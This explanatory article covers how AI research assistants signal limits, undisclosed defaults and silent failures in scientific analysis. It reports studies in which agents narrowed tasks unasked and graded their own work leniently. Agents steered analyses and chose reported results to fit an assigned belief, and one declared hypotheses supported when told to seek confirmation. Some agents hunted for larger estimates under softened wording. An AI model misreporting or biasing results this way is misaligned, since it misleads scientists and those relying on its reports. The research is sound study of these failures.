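# How AI research assistants signal the limits of their competence to scientists

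## What it means for a research tool to signal its limits

An AI research assistant is a computer system that analyses data or works through scientific papers for a scientist. Most are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including answers, summaries and computer code. An assistant that plans its own steps and runs code or other tools itself is called an agent.

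Scientists have adopted these systems quickly. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day. Respondents estimated that AI saves them just under seven hours a week. Torres (2026) pointed out in *No. 024* of the newsletter The Hallway Track that by September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all selling products made for scientists.

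Some of a research assistant's results are wrong, and some leave out things that matter. A wrong result usually looks much like a right one, with an equally fluent summary and clean figure. The scientist can redo the work, which defeats much of the purpose of using the tool, or look for something in the output that separates good results from bad. A competence signal is anything in a tool's output that indicates how far to trust a particular result, such as a warning, a stated confidence or a refusal to answer.

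### How an assistant handles a request

Suppose a biologist has measured gene activity in the livers of mice, some treated with a drug and some untreated. She asks an assistant which genes respond to the drug and whether anyone has already linked those genes to liver scarring. The first question requires data analysis and the second a literature search.

For the data half, the assistant's software sends the model the biologist's request and a list of available tools. The model produces only text, but some of that text is code, which the software runs. In Claude Science, a desktop application from the AI company Anthropic, the model writes code in Python, R or shell, the code runs in a sandbox (a sealed-off area of the user's computer), and connectors fetch data from scientific databases, according to the documentation page *Claude Science*. The code's output, such as a table or an error message,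 goes back to the model, which writes the next piece. The agent in Edison Scientific's *Introducing Edison Analysis* follows a similar loop by updating a Jupyter notebook, a document that holds code and its output together. For the mouse data, the loop might load the table, deal with missing values, correct for differences between samples and run a statistical test on every gene. The biologist specified none of those steps, so the model picks them.

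The literature half usually relies on retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of papers and puts the passages it finds into the model's input, and the model writes an answer that cites them. Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* describes two such interfaces on the research institute's Asta platform. One returns a ranked list of papers, and the other writes a report in sections with citations in the text. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes the same method at a much larger scale. The neuroscientist Jérôme Lecoq has sub-agents read thousands of papers and store each one's central claim and key number in a database, and other agents use the database to write a review section by section.

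Whether the tool runs code or searches for passages, the model ends by writing a summary, which may be all that a busy scientist reads. Because the summary is new text, it may not match the code that ran or the passages the search returned. Some developers therefore keep the model away from the data. *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* (Buntz, 2026) describes Elain, an agent from the laboratory-software company Sapio Sciences. Elain's model writes a database query, the database supplies the answer, and the scientist sees the executed search beside the results. This removes one way the model could invent data. The query can still be wrong, but a scientist who reads it has a chance of noticing.

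### What assistants can do in late 2026

The best systems now complete whole analyses from raw files. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports a test in which Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw chemical measurements and a two-sentence prompt. It returned finished results in 23 and 19 minutes, with a purity figure of 96.4% compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a benchmark of end-to-end bioinformatics investigations, the leading model on 5 November was Claude Sonnet 5.5, with 81.11%. Progress is fast. R&D World gave Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, 52.6% on a benchmark of agentic scientific research, up from 24.7% for its predecessor, Fable 5.

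Assistants also find mistakes that people have missed. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) describes a researcher who had an AI system test the algorithms in his published papers. The system flagged an error in one of them, which he confirmed before asking the journal to retract the paper.

Agents do much worse at open-ended research. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark built on 15 papers from United States national laboratories, had agents write follow-up papers in directions that the original scientists had proposed. The submissions were unreliable and incomplete, partly because the agents checked their own work leniently and narrowed the task without being asked. *DISCERN* (2026), another evaluation of scientific agents, found that they can be strong in one part of a workflow and weak in another. A benchmark score of 81% is therefore weak evidence that the statistical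 test in the mouse study came out right, and the biologist needs information about that particular result.

### Right and wrong results, with and without a warning

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, signals its limits by attaching a confidence score to each part of each prediction. Researchers use the scores to decide where to turn to other methods. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) presents AlphaFold as the model to follow, and says that the problem of getting equally reliable confidence estimates for open-ended scientific reasoning is still unsolved.

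For assistants built on language models, a common substitute is a second agent that checks the first. Anthropic's *The reviewer* documents the one in Claude Science. This agent compares the assistant's claims with the record of what ran, and looks for problems such as a number that contradicts its source file or a reported result that no code produced. If it finds a problem, a card appears in the conversation with the claim, the evidence and a link to the relevant place in the transcript. It doesn't re-run the analysis or judge whether the method suited the question. Phylo's *Scientific Review* describes the Biomni assistant's equivalent, which starts when the user presses a button and also looks for unstated limitations.

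A result is right or wrong, and it comes with a warning or without one, which makes four cases:

- **Wrong, with a warning.** The scientist has a reason to check before building on the result.
- **Right, without a warning.** The scientist uses the result and loses nothing.
- **Right, with a warning.** This is a false alarm. It costs the time of a needless check, or the result itself if the scientist throws it away.
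- **Wrong, without a warning.** The error passes into the research. In data analysis this includes the silent failure, a run that appears to succeed although its result is wrong or incomplete.

An evaluation has to count correct and incorrect results, both with and without a warning. If it counted only false alarms, a tool that never warns would score perfectly without helping anyone tell good results from bad. The same is true of a tool that always warns, if the evaluation counted only errors left unmarked.

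### Three sources of a limit

A warning is more useful if it gives the reason. The model may be unable to do the task, the data or the available sources may not support an answer, or the provider may have restricted the help the tool gives.

In *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie reported three kinds of limit that early users found in the tool. Lecoq found it weak at judging the quality of the papers it read, which is a limit of ability. The tool also could not open papers behind paywalls, so its reviews rested on incomplete sources. It refused questions about herpesviruses and tumours from the team of Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco. The refusals were in line with Anthropic's biosecurity rules, although Francis said the work had nothing to do with biosecurity.

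The remedy depends on the kind of limit. If the model can't do the task, a stronger model or a human expert might. If the study used too few mice to show an effect, a stronger model won't help, and the biologist needs more mice. If the missing evidence is behind a paywall, a library subscription will provide it. If the model is restricted from answering, the scientist needs to use another provider or apply for wider access. Such a restriction doesn't indicate whether the question has an answer.

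Confusing the three can therefore mislead a scientist. If an assistant could not open 40 of the 60 relevant papers but reports that "no studies link this gene to liver scarring," it presents a limit of its search as a finding about biology. Evaluators face the same difficulty with restrictions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests, Claude Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the prompts it refused, but significantly lower when testers scored refusals as failures. The second method combines what the model can't do and what its provider doesn't allow it to do in a single score.

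### Why a warning has to be selective

Many AI products carry a general disclaimer, and the Claude Science documentation has one too: "Claude can make mistakes." The statement is true and applies equally to every result, which is why it can't serve as a competence signal. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the difference exact:

P(wrong | warning) = P(warning | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(warning)

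The vertical bar means "given". Take a tool that gets 10% of its results wrong, and whose warning fires on 80% of the wrong results and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 results:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 results with a warning, 80 (64%) are wrong, compared with 20 (2.3%) of the 875 without one. The scientist can catch four-fifths of the errors by checking only the eighth of the results that have a warning.

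If 10% of the 1,000 results a research tool gives a scientist are wrong, and the tool puts a disclaimer on all of them, each result still has a 10% chance of being wrong after she reads the disclaimer. Putting a warning on a random half of the results would do no better, since warned and unwarned results would both be wrong 10% of the time.

*Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* sets out how the answer changes with each input. More false alarms mostly make a warning less informative. If they rise from 5% to 20% of correct results, a warned result is wrong only 31% of the time, while the error rate among unwarned results hardly changes, at 2.7%. More missed errors mostly make the absence of a warning less reassuring. If the warning catches 40% of errors rather than 80%, the error rate among unwarned results nearly triples, to 6.6%.

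The tool's underlying error rate also matters. At an error rate of 20%, close to that of the best score on BioMysteryBench, the original warning leaves 5% of unwarned results wrong, twice as many as before. A biologist who moves from a routine task to a harder one should therefore be less confident that a result without a warning is correct. She should also make sure that the check ran. Anthropic's reviewer runs automatically by default on its more expensive plans but is off by default on the Pro plan, where an absence of findings may mean only that the reviewer didn't run.

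People also respond more slowly, or less often, to alarms that are usually false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this pattern in workplaces where safety matters. Designers there set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, so most alarms are false. The arithmetic above assumes that the user acts on every warning, so it overstates the usefulness of a tool that warns too much.

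The evidence so far suggests that making a general disclaimer longer or more prominent doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 500 people on AI answers to health questions. One group saw only a generic disclaimer. Four others first read cards on the risks of language models, which varied in whether they focused on health and whether they explained how the risks arise. The cards lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation, but overall they didn't make people more confident about when to rely on the tool. This is consistent with the cards' content, which described language models in general and didn't help people tell one answer from another. However, the participants were members of the public, and the experiment measured their confidence in their decisions, not the quality of those decisions.

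*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory survey of 52 people, found no significant effect from moving a disclaimer or setting it in bold. Some respondents took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. The sample is too small for these results to be strong evidence.

### Why science is a special case

If a research tool gives a biologist a wrong list of genes, the biologist uses it to choose the next experiment, and the result of that experiment goes into a paper that other laboratories use. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten results, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If all ten passed the selective check above without a warning, that chance falls to about 21%. Real errors aren't independent, and some do no harm, so these figures show only how quickly small error rates add up.

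Practitioners make the same point about single steps. Ryan Kosai of the laboratory-automation company Potato told Buntz that getting liquid volumes only 95% right can ruin a whole experiment. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent, said much the same about one invented claim deep inside a long report.

Scientists also often can't check a tool's answer independently, because nobody knows the right answer yet. Mathematics is a partial exception, since a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language. In other fields, checking may take months in a laboratory. Google DeepMind recounts how the microbiologist José Penadés gave Co-Scientist a problem about antibiotic resistance that his team had already solved but not yet published. Within two days, the agent returned five possible explanations. He recognised the top one as correct because his team had spent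 most of a decade establishing it. A laboratory that hadn't done that work would have needed a long programme of experiments to test the five plausible hypotheses. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying AI output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which uses OpenAI's own usage data, reports that scientists follow up on about a third of their requests.

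Checking an assistant's work is even harder for the many scientists who have little training in programming. Assistants now let them run analyses that they could not have written. Data analysis is a large part of what scientists ask for. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions, and PyTorchKR's summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), puts the share at 33.7% in the Claude chatbot and 48.1% in the coding agent Claude Code. A biologist who can't read the code has no easy way to see that there was more than one way to treat the missing values in her data, or which one the assistant used.

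## Defaults: choices an assistant makes without saying so

The assistant's treatment of the missing values in the mouse data is a default, a choice a tool makes when the user has not specified one. Scientific software had defaults long before language models existed, and two of those defaults caused well-documented problems.

Microsoft Excel turns text that looks like a date into a date. This suits most spreadsheet users, but it also turns the gene name SEPT2 into 2 September. In 2016, Mark Ziemann and colleagues checked the spreadsheets that accompany genomics papers and found converted names in about a fifth of the papers that had gene lists. The committee that names human genes has since renamed the affected ones (SEPT2 is now SEPTIN2), and in 2023 Microsoft added a setting that turns the conversion off.

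The other case comes from brain imaging. Programs for functional brain scans look for clusters of neighbouring active points, and a threshold sets how active a point must be to count. Also in 2016, Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested three widely used programs on scans of healthy people at rest. They divided the people into groups at random, so a sound method should have reported a difference about 5% of the time. Some cluster analyses reported one up to 70% of the time, and loose thresholds produced more of these false results than strict ones. The developers of one program, FSL, later made its default threshold stricter. The developers of another, AFNI, fixed a bug and improved the statistical model behind its cluster test.

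In both cases the default was the same for every user, so one team could test it and the developer could change it for everybody. An assistant built on a language model has no fixed setting for most of its choices, so it may choose differently the next time someone asks the same question.

### Defensible choices, opposite results

Defaults are harder to object to than errors. Any competent reviewer would insist on correcting an error, but a default may be one of several defensible options, even though the choice among them can decide the conclusion.

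Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, had 20 people with no training in data analysis make charts with ChatGPT. Two of them got line charts of film budgets and earnings that had almost identical designs but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged each year's films in one session and added them up in the other. For example, if ten films earn an average of $20 million each in one year, and 50 films earn an average of $12 million each 20 years later, the average has fallen by 40% while the total has tripled from $200 million to $600 million. An investor choosing a film needs the average, and someone measuring the industry needs the total.

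The participants had little chance of noticing, since ChatGPT justified its design choices only 13 times over 60 sessions and 178 charts. Participants tried to check the data or the calculation three times. Trained scientists would probably check more often, but they too need to know that the assistant made a choice.

Different products can also have opposite defaults. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex survey data from many countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. An analyst can measure immigration as a stock (the immigrants who live in a country) or as a flow (those who arrive in a given period). Claude Code's main analysis put both measures into one statistical model, so that each estimate held the other measure constant. Codex used one measure at a time, because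 the two are correlated and hard to separate. In a sample of 342 statistical models from 20 human research teams, none used both together as the main variables. A scientist who switches from Codex to Claude Code may therefore change the analysis without deciding to.

### The forking-paths experiment

Human analysts disagree in the same way. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine didn't. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken used the term "garden of forking paths" for the set of analyses a researcher might have run.

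Studies of human teams usually record only the analysis that each team reported. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used AI agents instead, which let them log every analysis along the way. They chose four questions on which published research disagrees, and wrote two opposing beliefs for each:

| Question | Data | Opposing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for the welfare state? | International survey of social attitudes | Against or in favour of immigration |
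| Does coffee affect health? | US health and nutrition survey | Coffee is harmful or beneficial |
| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | US survey of high school students | Believer or sceptic |
| Does the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | American Gut Project | Believer or sceptic |

Each agent was a copy of Claude Code running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Miao and colleagues gave it a short paragraph stating one of the beliefs and told it to analyse the data rigorously, using its best statistical judgment, without asking for any particular result. In each of ten rounds, the agent designed and ran ten specifications, which are complete sets of choices about what to measure, whom to include, what to adjust for and which statistical method to use. It then picked one of the 100 specifications to report. There were 20 agents for each belief, which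 gave 160 reports.

On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results. For the immigration question, 42 human teams with a known stance on immigration had analysed the same survey. The estimates of the two human camps differed by 0.028 on average, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The two groups of agents differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to break any real link with welfare support, a gap of 0.008 remained, so at least some of the disagreement came from the agents' analytical choices alone.

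Most of the reports looked sound. GPT-5.4, a different model, checked a summary of each one for any error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 (86%), and the results above count only those. People with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report, and a majority passed 31 (78%). These pass rates are weak evidence that the analyses were right, because the human reviewers often disagreed and saw only about as much detail as a published paper gives. But the pass rates do show that a careful reader of an ordinary methods section would have had little reason to object to either side.

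### How a belief enters the analysis

The logs show that the agents' beliefs affected the results in two ways, which Miao and colleagues call exploration and selection.

Exploration is the choice of what to try next. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round, but the gap grew from round to round. For example, two agents found essentially the same small negative link between immigration and welfare support in a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration lowers support, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and planned to adjust for them. Either reaction would be reasonable from a human analyst, but the effects of such reactions add up over ten rounds. Analyses using the stock of immigrants tended to give negative results, while those using the flow tended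 to give positive ones, and the pro-immigration agents used flows more often.

Selection is the choice of which result to report. On every question, the specification agents finally picked was closer to their assigned belief than their tenth-round average.

Selection is easier to detect than exploration, because anyone with the log can compare the reported result with the other 99. Exploration biases the log itself, so even if an agent had picked its final specification at random from the last round, the result would still have leaned towards its belief.

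The topic of a question can affect how an assistant analyzes data, even when the user states no belief. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents synthetic health records and asked whether an exposure causes throat cancer. Only the exposure's label changed between versions: alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X". The data contained a real harmful effect, but an agent could hide it by adjusting for follow-up visits and medication, which come after the exposure and so may be part of its effect. GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure was harmful in every alcohol run but in only 12% of the vaccination runs. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the misleading adjustment in 6% of alcohol runs and 66% of vaccination runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred it under either label.

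It may be reasonable to demand more evidence for a surprising claim. Yang therefore built a second dataset in which the exposure had no effect and the same adjustment created a false harmful one. In this dataset, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes chose the adjustment for alcohol but never for vaccination. If the models had been consistently matching adjustments to exposures, their choices would not have reversed between datasets. The direction of the result seems to have influenced the choice of method, at least for these two models.

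Other evidence points to a smaller role for beliefs. Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code and Codex to act as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates stayed almost the same. Bertran and colleagues, in 4,946 runs on three datasets, found only a modest difference between agents told that a hypothesis was plausible and those told it was implausible. Telling agents to look for supporting results had a much larger effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions, depending on the dataset.

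The studies differ in ways that might explain this. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged across all the models an agent ran, and compared one belief with no belief. Miao and colleagues compared opposite beliefs, required 100 attempts in sequence, and looked at the single result each agent reported. A mild preference can affect the result more when an agent makes many attempts and reports one. The agents' underlying models also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

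### The m-value

If a reported result is one of many that the same data could have produced, it helps to know whether it is a typical one. Miao and colleagues propose a number for this, the m-value (short for multiverse value):

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

Here t is the reported result, and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a declared set of plausible analyses of the same data. The m-value's formula resembles that of a two-sided p-value, except that T varies with the choice of analysis instead of with new samples of data.

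Suppose agents run 200 plausible analyses of the biologist's mouse data, and four show an effect on a certain gene at least as large as the one she reported. The upper tail is 4/200, or 0.02, and the lower tail is far larger, so m is 0.04. Her result is among the most extreme 5% the data could have given.

Suppose a statistician objects that 100 of those analyses, none of them among the four, used a correction unsuited to this kind of experiment. Removing them raises m to 2 × 4/100, or 0.08. The data and the reported result haven't changed, but the result no longer falls in the extreme 5%. An m-value therefore means little until someone says which analyses count as plausible.

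In the immigration study, a procedure determined the analytic choices. A language model wrote supportive, opposing and neutral beliefs, and agents given those beliefs generated over 6,000 specifications, varying seven kinds of choice that the researchers had listed. An AI reviewer passed 4,392 of them. The whole set cost about $100. Miao and colleagues then compared 897 analyses by human teams with this set. If the human results had been random draws from the set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant human results, the share was 40%. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

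That reading assumes that the agents tried the same range of analyses as the people. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents hadn't used. Alizadeh and colleagues, working with other AI models on the same question, found that agents chose from a narrower range of country samples than human teams did. If people try a wider range of analyses than agents, more of their results will fall in the tails even without any selection. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with Codex, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. This shows that the m-value doesn't depend much on which of the two agents runs the procedure, but it doesn't test the procedure itself, which was the same both times.

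The list of seven choices is another weak point. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) argue that any list written in advance will miss some of the choices that matter. They note that when Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 items from their agents' analyses into prepared categories, about a third didn't fit, and that one choice outside the categories shifted a conclusion. The ForkSCOPE system instead builds the list afterwards, from the code the agents wrote. Padding a set of analyses with arbitrary variants is also a problem, because it can make a result look more or less typical, depending on where the variants fall.

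An unusual result can also be correct. In Yang's vaccination runs, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the misleading adjustment two-thirds of the time. If an m-value were computed from those runs, and the reviewer accepted the adjustment, the correct analysis would be in the minority. A low m-value is a good reason to examine the choices behind a result, but those choices still have to be judged on their merits.

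### When the model also produces the data

Many social scientists now use language models to create data, whereas the agents in the experiments above started with existing data. For example, a researcher might have a model label thousands of speeches as left-wing or right-wing, then test whether two parties differ. The labels depend on the model's version, the prompt's wording and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The software uses defaults for any of these that the researcher doesn't set. *OLAF* (2025) reports that published studies often leave out such details.

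Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a researcher's choice of model or settings leads to a wrong conclusion. They call this "LLM hacking", whether or not anyone intended it. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from published social science, and tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with human labels and once with the model's.

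| Source of labels | Finds an effect that isn't there | Misses a real effect | Gets the direction wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2, smallest version | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of the error rate when there is no effect and the error rate when there is one. By this measure, the smallest models were hardly better than random labelling, and the best models in the study still led to a wrong conclusion about three times in ten. On one task, conclusions drawn from labels that were 93% accurate were wrong half the time. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that if a model makes more mistakes on one group of texts than on another, its errors can look like a difference between the groups, and that each model has its own pattern of errors.

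Baumann and colleagues also looked at deliberate abuse. By trying the available models and a handful of prompts, someone could produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. With only the seven best models, which a reviewer would be unlikely to question, the figure was still 70%.

These rates come from models dating from 2025 or earlier. Current models probably do better, since better models made fewer errors. The benchmark was whether the human-labelled data gave a p-value below 0.05, so two analyses with p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 counted as opposite conclusions. Errors were most common near that threshold but remained substantial far from it, so the threshold doesn't account for all of them.

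One remedy is to have people label a sample. Using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced false positives to about 10%, although a sample that small misses many real effects. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also reduced false positives, but they raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a remedy for deliberate or half-deliberate tuning. Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, gives little protection when the data come from a model that anyone can run beforehand. Under their proposal, the researcher develops the method on current models, publishes the prompts, settings and analysis together with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the final analysis on the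 first qualifying model released afterwards. The researcher can't tune the prompts to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they are published. The wait for a qualifying model averaged 14.5 days between August 2025 and May 2026.

They tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models read pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories, although neither day was lower on average. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, 17 of the 23 false effects in the first task did not appear with the next model, nor did 32 of the 44 in the second. Thomas and colleagues then preregistered their own experiment, and six of seven false effects disappeared with the next release.

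Their published results suggest that many of these effects were chance fluctuations to begin with. In the diary task, a false effect meant choosing the second day at least 53% of the time, and 44 of the 184 valid combinations of model and settings (24%) did so. A conventional significance test would have required about 59%, which only two combinations reached. Of the 44, 12 (27%) produced a false effect again on the next model, so they were hardly more likely to do so than any other combination. This result favors the protocol, but testing on a fresh set of diaries might have worked as well.

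The protocol also can't help with a bias that successive models share. If every model mistakes sarcasm for hostility, the next one will confirm the error. And the protocol doesn't apply to the mouse study, where the data are already on the biologist's computer.

### Pressure on the written conclusion

After the numbers are in, the assistant still has to say what they mean. Language models tend towards sycophancy, which means adjusting an answer to suit what the user seems to want. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, tested this on statistical results. They wrote four summaries of a study, each with a known correct reading, and asked a model to interpret them under four kinds of instruction. Each combination ran 30 times, for 480 responses in all. A second model judged whether the conclusion had departed from the correct one:

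| What the data showed | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Told to look for significance | Told to be brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large study | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, in a study too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

When asked to be brutally critical, the model dismissed a real effect. When asked to look for significance in a study that was too small, it mostly did not claim a positive result, but it wrongly treated the study as credible evidence of no effect, an error that hardly counts as flattery. The instructions changed its tone much more than its conclusions. Under the critical instruction, the judge found a harsher or more defensive tone in at least 83% of responses to every kind of data, including data for which the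 conclusion never changed.

The instructions were extreme. The critical one was to focus exclusively on weaknesses, so a report was one-sided partly because the model was following instructions. Each type of data had only one summary, so the 30 runs show that the model is consistent but provide little evidence about other datasets. The judge's categories also overlapped. The judge marked nearly every critical reading of the real effect as both a changed conclusion and a change of tone alone, which by definition leaves the conclusion intact. The firmest result is the contrast with the neutral column, where the model almost always got the reading right.

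Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar weakness in agents that do the whole analysis. They told Claude Code and Codex to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates changed little, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%. For Codex, the share rose only from 15% to 25%.

The difference lay largely in how Claude Code turned many estimates into one verdict. Under the ordinary prompt, about half of its plans set a rule in advance, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, 12 of the 20 plans set no rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs ended in support. The rule for reaching a verdict is itself a default, and if nobody sets it beforehand, the agent can choose it after seeing the results. A scientist who read only the conclusion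 would have been misled, and checking the estimates alone would not have revealed the problem.

Requests that sound respectable may be more dangerous than open requests to cheat. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct, but searched through specifications for larger estimates when the request was phrased as reporting uncertainty.

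### Which defaults to disclose

An analysis contains far more defaults than anyone would read about. Alizadeh and colleagues compared statistical models on 174 substantive decisions. An assistant that listed all 174 would be fully transparent, but the biologist would probably miss the two or three that mattered to her. Like a general disclaimer, a complete list gives every choice equal weight.

Most defaults matter for reproducing a result exactly, but few change its meaning. Alizadeh and colleagues had two agents, Codex and Claude Code, try to reproduce 72 figures from a published paper. With the original code, both succeeded. With a description of the methods and results but no code, Codex matched 39% of the figures exactly and Claude Code less than 1%. The paper left out four choices about the sample, such as how to treat a code for "no answer" in the income data. Yet the agents agreed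 with the paper on direction and significance more than 91% of the time when they were given the paper's statistical model. An assistant should record choices like these in the code, where someone repeating the work can find them, and leave room in the summary for choices that change the conclusion.

An assistant can find many of the choices that affect a conclusion by changing one at a time, rerunning the analysis and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Miao and colleagues report a cost of about 1.6 cents per specification, so 50 reruns would cost about 80 cents. The assistant might then tell the biologist that it dropped genes with missing values, and that estimating those values instead would remove 14 of the 60 genes on her list. It doesn't need to tell her about the choices that made no difference.

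Changing one choice at a time will miss some combinations. In the immigration data, no single choice fully separated positive results from negative ones, although a program given all the choices together could predict the sign well. Showing users how each option changes the result is also risky, because they can then pick the option they like. Balaji and colleagues designed ForkSCOPE's display to avoid this by showing where analyses differ but hiding which option leads to which outcome.

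Asking beforehand avoids the problem for the few choices that an assistant can foresee. If the biologist decides how to treat missing values before she sees any results, she can't pick the method that gives the answer she prefers. Yang's experiment suggests that clearer instructions also help the agent. GLM-5.2's rates of affirmative conclusions for alcohol and vaccination differed by 88 percentage points under the original instructions. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt stated exactly which effect to estimate, and to 54 when the data description also identified the measurements taken after the exposure. Instructions alone aren't enough, since more than half of the gap remained.

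The summary should state what quantity the assistant estimated, what rule it used to reach a verdict, when it set that rule, and how many analyses it ran before choosing one, even if no rerun changes the result. Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting every combination of model and prompt that a researcher tried. Bertran and colleagues want authors to publish their prompts along with code and data, which would reveal any instruction to look for supporting results.

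An assistant's account of its own choices may be incomplete. Balaji and colleagues use the term "silent decision" for a choice that appears in an agent's code but not in its written report, and ForkSCOPE finds these decisions by comparing the two line by line. It is therefore safer to base a disclosure on the code that ran than on the model's summary. An outsider with the full logs can check either kind of disclosure.

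## Silent failure in data analysis

A silent failure leaves the scientist with a wrong or incomplete result, whereas an undisclosed default may still be a reasonable choice. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) defines a silent failure by three conditions: a tool call appears to succeed, the information it returns isn't sufficient for the task, and neither the agent nor the user gets adequate notice of the limitation.

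A timeout is a loud failure. If a database doesn't respond and the agent reports this, the scientist knows she has no answer and can try again later.

### How 1,000 records become "the records"

Singh and colleagues give the example of a database that has 10,000 matching records and returns only the first 1,000. The loss is easy to miss because an agent seldom reads a database directly. Suppose the biologist asks an agent what is known about a liver gene, and the agent queries such a database. Its request first goes to a wrapper, a small program that puts it into a form accepted by the database's application programming interface (API), which handles requests from other programs. The API sends at most 1,000 records at a time. The wrapper makes one request and passes on the result. The agent receives 1,000 well-formed records and no error message, so it reports on them as if they were the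 complete set.

Every component except the agent has worked as designed. A cap on the number of records in each reply keeps one user from overloading the database, and it would do little harm if the agent wrote "the first 1,000 of 10,000 records". Singh and colleagues call it "silent amplification" when a fairly harmless limit in one component leads to a false claim in another.

When an agent analyzes only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, the size of the error depends on the question. A count of the records would be too low by a factor of ten. An average might still be accurate if the first 1,000 records are typical, but databases often sort by date or relevance, so they may not be. Claims that something is absent are the least reliable. If five of the 10,000 records mention liver scarring, and the 1,000 are a random tenth of the total, the agent has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all five.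 It would then report that no record links the gene to scarring.

Real databases have such caps. The Electron Microscopy Data Bank holds more than 61,000 entries, and Singh and colleagues found that searches through its wrapper stopped at 1,000.

Even when a tool returns a complete result, part of it may not reach the model. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined 11,189 tool results in a working agent system. The harness, the software that runs an agent's tool calls and passes the results to the model, shortened 3,827 of them (34%) to fit a length limit. It kept the beginning of each result and dropped the rest. One field reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls, while another field in the same results did so in 99.3%.

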